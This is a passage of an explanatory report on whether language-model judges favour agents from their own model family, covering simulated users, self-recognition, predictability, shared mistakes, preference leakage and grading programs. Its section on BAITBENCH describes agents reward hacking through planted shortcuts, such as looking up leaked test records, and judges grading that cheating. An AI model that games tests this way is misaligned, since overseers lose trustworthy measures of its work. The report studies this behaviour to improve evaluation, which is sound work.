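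Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, use a different control that needs only one judge. They take cases where the judge's own answer is worse than a rival's and replace the judge's answer with another model's answer that is also worse than the rival's. If the judge chooses the replacement about as often as it chose its own answer, it was probably just unsure which answer was better. On one set of chat prompts, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers a 39.1% chance of winning, only 6.8 points more than it gave the replacements. About half of the self-preference results they re-examined lost statistical significance under this control.

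### When a related model plays the user

Some agent benchmarks use another language model to play a customer or colleague. This simulated user can affect the result before any judge sees it. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) changed only the simulated user for a GPT-5.5 agent, and the average task score moved by 15.2 points.

If a customer simulated by Claude gives Claude agents the details they need sooner than it gives them to other agents, the Claude agents will complete more tasks. Both judges read the same successful conversations, so this advantage becomes part of the candidate effect. The difference of differences can still measure the judges' family preference correctly, but it does not capture the simulated customer's preference.

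*Claw-Eval* (2026) reran its conversations with a new model as both simulated user and judge. When GPT-5.4 took over both roles from Claude, the GPT-5.4 agent's score fell by 13.1 points, while the Claude and Gemini agents' scores fell by an average of 25.0. When Gemini took over, the Gemini agent lost 7.9 points and the other two lost 5.2 each. The agent from the new judge's family therefore lost 11.9 points less than the average of the other two in the first case and 2.7 points more in the second.

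These figures are hard to interpret because both roles changed together. They also include half of any advantage the Claude agent had in the original setup, because it lost that advantage and was one of two agents in each comparison group.

A fuller test would run every agent with simulated users from two or more families and have every judge grade all the conversations. Differences between the judges' grades for the same conversation would show the judges' preferences. The simulated users' preferences would show in how often each agent succeeded with each user, with success ideally checked by a program.

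Bodhwani and colleagues reran all their agents with GPT-5.4 in place of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated user. The rank correlation between the judge's scores and actual task success was 0.93, compared with 0.94 before. But the correlation can stay high even if a simulated user helps agents built on models from its own family to succeed, because their judge scores and success rates both rise.

Reading the conversations may not reveal favouritism. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) tested simulated users that deliberately favoured certain agents. Those agents' scores and ranks changed substantially, but the available measures of the simulated users' behaviour changed only slightly.

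## Whether Claude judges favour Anthropic models

One study that compares a Claude judge with judges from other developers finds a clear preference for Claude agents on customer-service tasks. Others find effects close to zero on machine-learning tasks and on conversations that test a model's honesty and safety. Much of the disagreement comes from how widely the judges spread their scores and which outside judge each study uses for comparison.

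Spiliopoulou and colleagues found in *Play Favorites* (2025) that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored their own answers, and those of related models, higher than human ratings justified. Those judges are several generations old and were not grading agents.

### Extra credit on customer-service work

Bodhwani and colleagues report the largest preference. They had 25 agents handle retail and airline requests from tau2-bench, which produced about 3,700 conversations. Each judge read the whole conversation, including the tool calls, and scored the service from 1 to 7, giving most weight to whether the agent followed company policy and resolved the request. Two of the four judges were Claude models and two were GPT models. A separate, mostly automated check established whether the agent had completed the task.

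Relative to GPT-5.5's scores, Claude Opus 4.8's scores favoured Claude agents over other agents by 0.75 points. The equivalent figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 relative to GPT-5.4 is 0.67. Neither figure has an uncertainty interval. The paper calls the effect self-preference, but the Claude agents ran on Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, so neither Claude judge was grading its own model, and any preference shown here would be for the model family.

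The GPT agents in the comparison group probably inflate the estimate only slightly, because they are 3 of the 19 non-Claude agents. If each judge favoured its own family by the same amount and every agent had equal weight, the preference would be 0.65 points instead of 0.75.

Differences in how widely the judges spread their scores could matter much more, because a wider spread can enlarge the lead of better agents. On retail tasks, the agents' average scores covered a range of 4.56 points under Sonnet 4.5 and 3.56 under GPT-5.4. On airline tasks, the ranges were 2.03 and 1.19. The Claude agents completed 78% of their tasks on average, while the others completed 51%. That lead is 46% of the gap between the worst agent (28%) and the best (87%).

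If each judge's scores rose in proportion to task success, Sonnet 4.5's wider range would add about 0.46 points to the Claude agents' lead on retail tasks and 0.39 on airline tasks. Only 0.2 to 0.3 of the 0.67 points could then reflect a preference. This calculation is rough, because a range depends on the two most extreme agents and scores may not rise in proportion to success. It also covers only one pair of judges, and the difference in spread between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 may be larger or smaller.

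The remainder could come from either judge. The table compares the judges' rankings of the 25 agents with the ranking by task success, where 1 is best.

| Agents | Average rank by task success | Average rank, Opus 4.8 judge | Average rank, GPT-5.5 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six Claude agents | 5.5 | 7.7 | 10.5 |
| Three GPT agents | 6.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Two Qwen3-235B agents | 12.5 | 12.5 | 5.0 |

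The Opus 4.8 judge ranked five of the six Claude agents lower than they would rank by success rate, and put all three GPT agents at the top. GPT-5.5 ranked the Claude agents lower still. It placed both Qwen3-235B agents, which completed fewer than 60% of their tasks, above every Claude agent, including one that completed 87%. Some of the 0.75 points may therefore reflect GPT-5.5 underrating Claude agents rather than Opus 4.8 overrating them.

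These ranks do not prove that either judge was wrong, because the judges were also scoring service quality. GPT agents may have followed policy more carefully or explained themselves better. But if task success is the standard, the Claude judge, Opus 4.8, was more accurate. Across all agents, its ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking by success, compared with 0.84 for GPT-5.5's ranking.

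A preference of this size could still affect a decision. If a company releases any agent that scores at least 5, an agent whose work deserves 4.5 would fail, while an equally good Claude agent given 0.75 extra points would pass. Opus 4.8 also misranked close competitors, giving the less successful agent the higher score in 31% of pairs whose success rates differed by less than 10 percentage points. GPT-5.5 did so in 39% of these pairs, so family preference is unlikely to be the main cause.

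### Little sign of a preference in two other studies

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) asked judges to detect reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing what the task intended. Seven agents worked on small machine-learning tasks, each with a planted shortcut that raises the score on a public test set but not on hidden data. In one task, records from the same source appear in both the training data and the public test set, so an agent can look up part of the answer instead of predicting it. The judge sees the agent's code, a record of the run and the score on the hidden data, then decides whether the submitted solution counts as reward hacking.

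Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each judged all 1,258 runs. Four of the agents, built on two Gemini models, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, belong to neither judge's family. They supply the baseline that the customer-service study lacks. The published counts give these rates:

| Agents | Runs | Flagged by Claude judge | Flagged by GPT judge | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (2 agents) | 360 | 70.0% | 75.6% | 5.56 |
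| GPT (1 agent) | 180 | 48.9% | 51.1% | 2.22 |
| Neither family (4 agents) | 718 | 48.6% | 53.3% | 4.74 |

The Claude judge flagged fewer runs than the GPT judge in every group, so it was more lenient in general. The gap between the judges was 0.82 percentage points wider for Claude agents than for the neutral agents, which Prasad and colleagues report as −0.82 (95% interval −4.16 to +2.50). The negative value means that the Claude judge flagged slightly less cheating by Claude agents than its general leniency would predict, which is the direction a preference for them would produce. The difference amounts to about 3 of the 360 runs, and the interval ranges from extra leniency on about 15 runs to extra severity on about 9.

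Most of the 0.82 points come from a task whose labels are random coin flips. A score well above 50% on this task suggests that the agent fitted its solution to the public answers, while a score just above 50% may be luck. The judges agreed less often here than on the other tasks. Of the 120 Claude runs, the Claude judge flagged 22 and the GPT judge flagged 36. Of the 240 neutral runs, they flagged 23 and 46, respectively.

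On this task, the Claude judge was about 2 percentage points more lenient towards Claude agents. Proportionally, it was less lenient towards them, flagging 61% as many Claude runs as the GPT judge did but only 50% as many neutral runs. This is weak evidence of favouritism, because the direction of the preference depends on which measure is used. The estimated preference was 0.4 percentage points on one of the other two tasks and zero on the other.

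The Claude judge also flagged its own model for cheating most often, in 74% of the Opus 4.6 agent's runs. GLM-5.2, a judge from a third developer, flagged 59.5% of all runs, almost the same as the GPT judge's 59.4% and above the Claude judge's 54.8%. However, neither GLM-5.2's verdicts nor GPT-5.4's are ground truth. People labelled a small set of mostly difficult runs, and on the 25 with clear labels, the Claude and GPT judges each matched the human verdict 19 times.

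A second study with little sign of a preference, *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026), tests how models behave under pressure rather than how well they complete a job. Petrova and Burden wrote or generated 904 scenarios with conflicting instructions, persistent users or simulated tools. In one, a user wants help polishing a pitch for a business that loses $90 on each customer, and cites past fundraising success when the model objects. The model should keep pointing out the problem. The scenarios are mostly conversations, so they resemble agentic work less than the machine-learning tasks do.

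The study's main judge, Claude Opus 4.5, scores each conversation from 1 to 5. To check for bias, Petrova and Burden had three judges score the same set of about 450 transcripts. The table's last column divides each lead by the standard deviation of that judge's scores, which removes differences in how widely the judges spread their scores.

| Judge | Average score | Lead of Claude models | Lead in standard deviations |
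|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.06 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.43 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.15 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

All three judges scored the Claude models higher than the others, and the Claude judge gave them the smallest lead in raw points. After the adjustment for spread, the lead it gave them was about 0.01 larger than the average lead from the two outside judges. The Claude judge scored conversations 0.63 points higher on average than GPT-5.2 did, but it was about equally lenient towards all models.

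Petrova and Burden give no margin of error for the 0.01 result, but the correlations between the judges allow a rough estimate. If all 24 models contributed equally, so that Claude models produced an eighth of the transcripts, the margin would be about 0.3 points either way. That would rule out a very large preference, but not one big enough to explain Claude Sonnet 4.5's 0.13-point lead over GPT-5.2 at the top of the benchmark's ranking under the Claude judge.

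The transcripts in the check also differ from the benchmark as a whole. Across all the scenarios, the Claude models' average score is 0.93 points above that of the other models, nearly three times their lead in the check. The average score is also lower, at 3.73 compared with 4.06 in the check. The check may have included stronger non-Claude models or easier scenarios, so the judges' agreement there might not hold for the full benchmark.

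Petrova and Burden argue that if the Claude judge favoured Claude's style for its own sake, the outside judges would not give Claude models a similar lead. This argument only addresses a preference unique to Claude judges, because three judges that all favoured carefully qualified answers, for example, could all overrate the same models. Human ratings of 50 transcripts correlated well with the Claude judge's scores (0.84), but people and the judge seldom chose the same faults to explain a low score (agreement of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1).

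### When the judge is only part of the grading

*Claw-Eval* comes closer to real agentic work, but it replaces the judge and the simulated user at the same time. In its 38 professional consultations, Claude Opus 4.6 plays a client who reveals information only when asked, then judges the agent. The agent gets credit for a task only if it passes all three of its attempts. The rerun put Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4 in both roles. Converted from percentages, the results are:

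| Agent | Tasks passed, Claude in both roles | Tasks passed, Gemini in both roles | Tasks passed, GPT in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26 | 24 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25 | 22 | 13 |
| GPT-5.4 | 23 | 21 | 18 |

The Claude agent came first each time, ahead of the runner-up by one, two and one tasks. The paper argues that a bias towards Claude would have made this lead largest when Claude filled both roles. But the runner-up was the Gemini agent in two cases and the GPT agent in the other, so the three leads do not compare the same pair of agents.

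Comparing the Claude agent with one rival at a time avoids this. The Claude agent led the GPT agent by three tasks whether Claude or Gemini played both roles, which gives no sign of a preference. It led the Gemini agent by six tasks when GPT played both roles but by only one when Claude did, so it did relatively worse under its own family. All these numbers are small enough that a few tasks could change the conclusions.

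The Claude agent still came first among these three agents in the rerun, where Claude was neither judge nor client. This doesn't rule out bias in the Claude judge, because the effects of a lenient Claude judge and an unhelpful Claude client could have cancelled out. In a separate check, the Claude judge's score matched the human score on 94 of 100 rubric items, but six mismatches are too few to compare the judge's errors across model families.

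Claude Opus 4.6's rank also depends on the metric. With Claude in both roles, it ranks first of 14 models by tasks passed on all three attempts, but fourth by average score, behind Claude Sonnet 4.6, MiMo V2 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A reader who saw only the first ranking might suspect favouritism, but the second gives little reason to.

A judge panel also makes a single judge's preference harder to see. *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds tests from recorded sessions of coding and general-purpose agents. Each test stops just before the original agent did something undesirable, such as repeating a failed command without reading the error log, and a new model writes the next step. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 each score that step from 0 to 5, and it passes if the average is at least 4.

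Claude Opus 4.8 passed most often, at 33.5%, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro at 29.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol came fifth at 27.2%, so a place on the panel did not guarantee a high rank. The panel also limits each judge's influence, because the three scores must add up to at least 12 for a response to pass. Even a response that gets a 5 from the Claude judge needs at least 7 in total from the other two.

The Claude judge can still decide borderline cases. If the other judges give a 3 and a 4, the response passes with a 5 from the Claude judge and fails with a 4. If an extra point from the Claude judge turned a fail into a pass for about 4 in 100 of Opus 4.8's responses, that would account for its whole lead over DeepSeek. The combined pass rates do not show how often this happened. In a check of 84 tests, the panel agreed with human pass-or-fail verdicts 81% of the time, close to the rate at which the two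 human judges agreed with each other. The panel tended to give higher scores than they did.

### Why the estimates differ

The table puts the separate estimates on one sign convention. A positive number means that Claude agents gained from having the Claude judge.

| Study | Claude judge | Compared with | Work judged | Extra credit for Claude agents | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodhwani and colleagues | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | about 3,700 service conversations | +0.75 on a 1–7 scale | none given |
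| Bodhwani and colleagues | Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.4 | same conversations | +0.67 on a 1–7 scale | none given |
| Prasad and colleagues | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | 1,258 machine-learning runs | +0.82 percentage points | −2.50 to +4.16 |
| Petrova and Burden | Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | about 450 transcripts | −0.05 on a 1–5 scale | none given |
| Petrova and Burden | Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | same transcripts | −0.01 on a 1–5 scale | none given |
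| *Claw-Eval* | Opus 4.6 (also simulated user) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38 consultations | 0 tasks | none given |
| *Claw-Eval* | Opus 4.6 (also simulated user) | GPT-5.4 | 38 consultations | −5 tasks | none given |

At face value, the customer-service estimate conflicts with the one from *Pressure Reveals Character*, but the two may be compatible after allowing for spread. An extra 0.75 points on a scale from 1 to 7 is equivalent to 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 5, which is outside the rough margin of 0.3. If about 0.2 to 0.3 points remain after allowing for spread, as in the calculation for Sonnet 4.5, the equivalent is 0.14 to 0.19 points. Petrova and Burden's check could easily have missed a preference that small.

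The choice of outside judge may explain some of the remaining difference. Bodhwani and colleagues compared each Claude judge only with a GPT judge, which may have underrated Claude agents. Petrova and Burden used two outside judges from different developers, and both gave Claude models a lead similar to the one the Claude judge gave them.

The form of the verdict also affects how easily favouritism shows. On a seven-point scale, a judge can add half a point to any conversation it favours, but a yes-or-no verdict changes only when the work is borderline. In the machine-learning study, the judges agreed on about 97% of runs in the two tasks with a clear shortcut, which left little room for a preference to appear. Small average effects there do not rule out favouritism on borderline runs.

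Subjective criteria may also leave judges more room for favouritism. A judge can use the code and the hidden score to check whether a solution copied answers from related records, but good service is harder to define. This fits the contrast between the customer-service and machine-learning results. It cannot be the full explanation, because Petrova and Burden's criteria also require judgement and their check found almost no difference.

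The six Claude agents in the customer-service study are three models, each run at two randomness settings. Thousands of conversations can give a precise estimate for those three models, but they provide little evidence of how much the effect would vary across other Claude models. The judges also differ from study to study. Opus 4.8 may have a preference that Opus 4.5 did not, or the reverse, and no study in the table tests several Claude judges against the same neutral baseline.

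### Other families and grading without rivals

The evidence for a preference is at least as strong for GPT judges. In the machine-learning study, the estimate for the GPT judge is +2.51 percentage points, three times the size of the Claude judge's, and its interval only just includes zero (−0.14 to +4.88). Prasad and colleagues calculate both estimates by subtracting the GPT judge's flag rate from the Claude judge's, so leniency towards a judge's own family gives a negative figure for Claude and a positive one for GPT. The GPT estimate rests on a single agent, so it could reflect something particular to GPT-5.4's work.

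*Claw-Eval* provides similar evidence. When GPT replaced Claude as both judge and simulated client, the GPT agent gained seven tasks relative to the Gemini agent, although the change of client could explain this. Awuni and colleagues found that open-weight judges from all four families they tested favoured chat answers from their own family. A preference for related models, where it exists, is therefore not unique to Claude.

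Most of these comparisons test whether a judge is fair between families. When a Claude judge grades only Claude agents, its general leniency matters too. If the judges in the machine-learning study had graded only the Claude agents, Opus 4.6 would have reported reward hacking in 70.0% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 75.6%. Most of that difference comes from Opus 4.6's leniency towards all agents. This general leniency would largely cancel out in a ranking against other developers' agents, but all of it would affect a figure about Claude alone.

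The gap can be larger when judges score on a wide scale. In the customer-service study, GPT-5.5's general harshness of about 0.8 points and the 0.75 points of extra credit together imply that Opus 4.8 scored Claude agents about 1.4 points higher than GPT-5.5 did, and other agents about 0.6 points higher. A developer that relied on its own model to track its own agents would have no scores from a rival's model to help it distinguish general leniency from a preference for those agents.

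## Why a judge might favour related models

A judge may overrate related models for several reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. Removing the agent's name from its work would help if the judge reacts to the name, but not if the judge and the agent misunderstand the task in the same way.

### Recognising its own text

An early explanation was that models favour their own text because they recognise it. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* tested this in 2024 with summaries of news articles. GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from those of people and two other models with 73.5% accuracy. Training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with 500 articles to recognise their own summaries raised their accuracy above 90%. The better a version of either model recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them.

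This correlation does not prove that recognition causes the preference, as the researchers acknowledge. Training a model to identify its own summary could also teach it to pick that summary when asked which is better. In another test, they labelled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels. On one set of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred the summary labelled with their own name, but on the other set the swap made no clear difference. A name can therefore sway a judge, as Chae and colleagues also found, but this does not show that judges recognise unlabelled text.

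Judges can also favour text that they fail to recognise. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small "student" models on answers written by larger models, then used the larger models as judges. Most of the judges favoured their own students. But when asked whether an answer came from their student, they were right only 30% to 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

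### Preferring predictable text

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges prefer text they find predictable. They measured this with perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the judge assigns to token i, and N is the number of tokens. If every token had a probability of 50%, the perplexity would be 2, and at 25% it would be 4. A model usually assigns low perplexity to its own text. If related models write similarly, the same mechanism could produce family preference.

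Wataoka and colleagues compared judges' choices between chatbot answers with people's votes. Four of the six models they tested favoured low-perplexity (more predictable) answers more strongly than people did. For those four, the effect was about the same whether or not the judge had written one of the answers, which suggests that predictability matters more than authorship.

The test left out GPT-4, the most biased judge in the study, because its developer did not make the necessary probabilities available. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer and 42.5% when they preferred the other one. Predictability may also accompany some other quality that the judge favours. The same limitation applies to the 61% drop in the family coefficient that Awuni and colleagues found after adding predictability to their regression.

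Rewriting the answers gives stronger evidence. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair in the same style. Llama 3.1 8B gave its own answers a win rate 18.7 percentage points higher than outside judges did before the rewrite, and 7.2 points higher afterwards. The way an answer reads therefore seems to matter, but the rewrite changed both style and predictability, so the result does not show which one the judge responds to.

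### Making the same mistakes

A judge can favour a related model without preferring its writing at all. Suppose that a judge has no answer key, so it answers each question itself and passes any answer that matches its own. The judge answers 70% of questions correctly, and two agents each answer 60% correctly. One agent is unrelated to the judge, while the other tends to fail on the same questions and give the same wrong answers:

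| | Unrelated agent | Related agent |
|---|---|---|
| Judge is wrong when the agent is right (m) | 30% | 10% |
| Judge is wrong when the agent is wrong | 30% | 60% |
| Judge gives the same wrong answer as the agent (f) | 10% | 40% |
| Measured pass rate | 0.46 | 0.70 |

The related agent gains 24 points even though the two agents are equally accurate. The judge passes more of the related agent's wrong answers because it makes the same mistakes, and more of the agent's right answers because the two models share the same knowledge.

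In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern on 8,707 exam questions. They used the multiple-choice versions to measure 39 models' accuracy and the similarity between each model's answers and each judge's. Their similarity measure has the same form as Cohen's kappa but calculates chance agreement from the models' accuracy, so two models do not count as similar just because both are usually right. The models also answered the questions in free text, and nine judges marked those answers without an answer key.

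Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Some of this reflects accuracy, since the better models were also more like the judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained significant for all nine judges. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice questions, by 51% to 41%.

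Goel and colleagues say they have not established causation, which would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable. Similar models may also write alike, so a preference for style could produce the same correlation. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is also an imperfect measure of the quality of the free-text answers.

Shared mistakes matter most in factual grading because the judge can end up using its own belief as the standard. To check whether a revenue figure is right, the judge often has to solve the same problem the agent solved, which it doesn't have to do when judging whether an email sounds polite.

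Tools may not help if the judge misreads the task. Suppose a user asks an agent for last year's revenue, and a note in the workbook says that the company's financial year runs from July to June. The agent misses the note and adds up January to December. A related judge opens the workbook, makes the same mistake and passes the answer. An unrelated judge that reads the note would fail the answer, as would the related judge if the rubric specified July to June.

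If every model made this mistake, every judge would pass the answer, and f would rise without any family preference. Goel and colleagues found signs of a trend in this direction among 130 models, where more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. As models improve, a judge from another developer may therefore offer less protection against shared mistakes.

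### Training on text written by the judge

Developers often train a new model on answers that an existing model wrote. The new model can pick up the older one's habits, and the older model, when used as a judge, may then give higher scores to answers that show those habits. Li and colleagues call this preference leakage, and it can occur between models from different developers.

In their main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, then did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B. They started from versions of Mistral and Qwen that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, because that training might already have included other models' answers. They then compared the trained copies in pairs on two sets of chat prompts. Each pair was judged by both of the models whose answers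 had been used to train it.

To calculate the preference leakage score, Li and colleagues take each student's win rate from its own teacher, subtract its average win rate from both teachers, and divide by that average. They then average the two students' results. If the students are equally good, a score of 23.6% means that each teacher gives its own student a win rate of 61.8% and the other student 38.2%.

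| Teachers and judges | Score with Mistral students | Score with Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The effect is large only when Gemini is one of the teachers. Each score combines two judges' preferences. If each judge contributed a fixed amount, the Mistral scores would fit contributions of about 20 points from Gemini, 4 from GPT-4o and −4 from Llama. Alternatively, GPT-4o and Llama may favour similar answers, in which case neither would strongly favour its own student over the other's. The experiment therefore shows that preference leakage can be strong, but not that every judge favours its students.

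The effect was weaker when the judge was a model related to the teacher than when it was the teacher itself. The score for the GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash students fell from 23.6% to 8.9% with GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro as judges, and to 2.8% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to 2.8% to a more distant relationship between judge and teacher. But these judges are also older and weaker, and a judge that often picks at random will show little preference for either student.

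The training method mattered too. When the teachers only chose between pairs of answers and the student learned from those choices, the score was 5.2%. When the researchers mixed a teacher's answers with other training data, the score rose with the teacher's share, with no clear threshold below which the effect disappeared.

Surface features explain part of the preference. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the students' answers to remove their style while keeping the meaning. The score for the GPT-4o and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the formatting had a similar effect. For the Llama and Gemini students, removing style lowered the score less, from 18.8% to 14.6%.

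Models can also inherit habits from a shared starting point. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) studied judges that handle images as well as text. Among models built on Qwen, the judge favoured the other model in 9 of 12 pairings. If favouring and disfavouring were equally likely and the pairings were independent, 9 or more would show a preference about 7% of the time, so this result is only suggestive.

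### When the judge's model did better work

A strong model may rate its own answers highly because they are right. On the checkable tasks in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (maths problems, factual questions and short programs), eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The judges that solved more problems chose their own answers more often and were also better at identifying the correct answer.

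In maths comparisons where only one answer was correct, Qwen 2.5 72B was right about 97% of the time when it chose its own answer. On the factual questions and programs, the largest Qwen and Llama judges were right between 81% and 89% of the time when they chose their own.

These percentages do not show that the judge was fair, though. If its own answer is correct in 95 of 100 such comparisons, a judge that always chooses itself will be right 95% of the time. Cases where the judge's own answer is wrong and the other is right are more revealing. Qwen 2.5 72B still chose its own answer in 86% of these cases in maths and 73% on factual questions. On the programs, the large models did so roughly 50% to 75% of the time.

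This remaining preference harms a benchmark, but it may not be favouritism. A model that made an error while solving a problem may repeat it while judging and mistake the wrong answer for the right one. It would then favour the same wrong answer from any model. Roytburg and colleagues' test with replacement answers addresses a similar problem.

### Whether a more capable judge is fairer

Two studies appear to disagree about whether more capable models favour their own answers less. Chen and colleagues had Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes compare their own answers with Llama 3.1 70B's. The smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, gave itself a win rate 41.7 points higher than outside judges did. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the difference was 2.1 points. But *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found no clear link between capability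 and self-preference among 20 models.

Much of the disagreement may come from how Chen and colleagues measured bias. Suppose the smallest Qwen model's answers deserve to win 8% of the time. A judge that picked at random would choose them 50% of the time, a difference of 42 points without any favouritism. Better judgement would remove this difference even if it left a real preference unchanged. The outside verdicts are also imperfect. They came from three other language models, which agreed with people on 74% of 100 sampled comparisons.

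Yang and colleagues tried to compare answers of equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers to 100 chat prompts from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their scores were within 0.25 points. Each judge then saw pairs containing its own answer in both orders. The measure of self-preference is

β = (share of pairs in which it chose its own answer both times) − (the same share for a designated answer when other models wrote both)

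Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, so its β is about 0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in 19.3% of pairs, against a baseline of 42.2%, which gave it the lowest β, −0.23. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly favoured others'.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether each judge could pick the better of two answers when the difference in quality was large. In the published figures, success on this test has a correlation of 0.17 with β and 0.34 with the size of the bias regardless of direction. With only 20 models, neither correlation differs significantly from zero.

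However, the test may be a poor measure of capability. DeepSeek-R1 picked the better answer only 55% of the time and Kimi K2 Thinking only 51%, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B picked it 77% of the time. Judges had to reply with a single letter, which may not suit models that normally reason at length before answering.

Yang and colleagues also use a baseline intended to remove general style preferences, but it would not always do so. The baseline includes each pair of outside answers twice, with each answer as the designated one in turn, so a judge's liking for lists would cancel out there. If the judge's own answer contains lists and the other does not, that liking would still count as self-preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5's low β could likewise mean that GPT-5 and Gemini rate Claude's answers more highly than Claude does. This β measures how Claude treats its own chat answers, so it does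 not contradict the favourable scores that the same judge gave to related customer-service agents.

A more capable judge is probably more accurate, but its remaining errors may still favour its own answers. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, stronger models gave wrong answers less often but were more likely to choose their own answer when it was wrong. Suppose a weak judge's own answer is the wrong one in 40 of 100 comparisons and it chooses that answer half the time, while a strong judge's is wrong in 10 and it chooses that answer 86% of the time. The weak judge would choose its own wrong answer 20 times and the strong judge about 9 times, so upgrading the judge would reduce these errors even though the strong judge favours its wrong answers at a higher rate.

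### From chat answers to agents' files and actions

These experiments used chat answers, summaries, exam questions and short programs, so applying their results to agents requires some inference. A spreadsheet cell or database record has little style to recognise. Judges also usually grade one attempt at a time, and in the summary experiment only GPT-4 could identify its own work to any useful degree without a second summary for comparison. But a trajectory may contain plans, code comments and progress messages, and a log may name the model. Recognition could still affect a judge that reads the whole trajectory.

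Predictability should matter less when a judge scores a file whose contents the task largely determines. It could matter more for a sequence of actions, if the judge can predict a related agent's next command more easily and rates the agent as more competent as a result. The perplexity experiments did not test this, but an evaluator could, by comparing a judge's scores for trajectories that reach the same correct state by different routes.

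Shared mistakes are the cause of bias most likely to carry over to agentic tasks, because they do not depend on writing style. A judge of agentic work often has to decide what the user meant, which files are relevant and whether the job is complete, and it may make the same wrong decisions as a related agent. Program checks and detailed rubrics leave fewer of these decisions to the judge. The evidence from exam questions makes this plausible but does not show how often judges and agents misread the same long task.

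Preference leakage probably depends on the type of work. Li and colleagues found the least on mathematical questions and more on writing and programming. An agent's reports and code may therefore show habits it learned from its teacher model, which a calendar entry cannot show. To test this directly, researchers could train two copies of the same agent on trajectories from different teachers, have both teachers judge the results, and use a program to check which attempts succeeded.

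## How to reduce and correct judge error

An evaluator can try to prevent grading errors by changing what grades the work, what the judge sees or how many judges vote. Alternatively, the evaluator can measure the judge's errors on a human-labelled sample and correct the score. Most remedies reduce one kind of error and leave another in place, so the choice depends on whether false passes, false fails or family preference is the main concern.

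### Replacing the judge with a program

A program that inspects the result belongs to no model family, gives the same verdict every time, and is unaffected by a confident closing message from the agent. It still has error rates f and m, because its author has to decide in advance what to check.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, compared tests with human review in its *Research Update*, using 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model. It passed the project developers' own tests, which it did not see, in 38% of runs (95% interval 19% to 57%). METR then reviewed 15 submissions by hand and found none that the projects could have merged without further work.

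How often the tests were wrong depends on what counts as success. Four of the 15 reviewed submissions passed the developers' tests. If success means code that is ready to merge, all 15 submissions failed and the tests wrongly passed four, so the false-pass rate f is 27%. If success means that the core function works, the tests made one error, passing one of the 12 submissions with faulty core code. They passed all three that worked. The other faults were mostly thin test coverage, poor documentation and bad formatting, which the developers' tests did not check. METR estimates that a submission that passed would have needed another 26 minutes of human work on average.

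Grading programs also reject good work. In *Who Grades the Graders?*, Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) reviewed graders for OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer-use tasks. They work at Scale AI, which makes training tasks for agents. In one task, the agent has to schedule a meeting by email and calendar. An agent that succeeds by a slightly different route, or with a small difference in formatting, scores zero, the same as an agent that did nothing. In another, the agent compiles a checklist from ten files, and the grader compares the result with a single reference file. A leading model scored 0 on this task and two weaker models scored 1. The grader may be right, since a strong model can fail a task that weaker ones complete, but its single yes-or-no comparison gives no credit for the dozens of steps before it.

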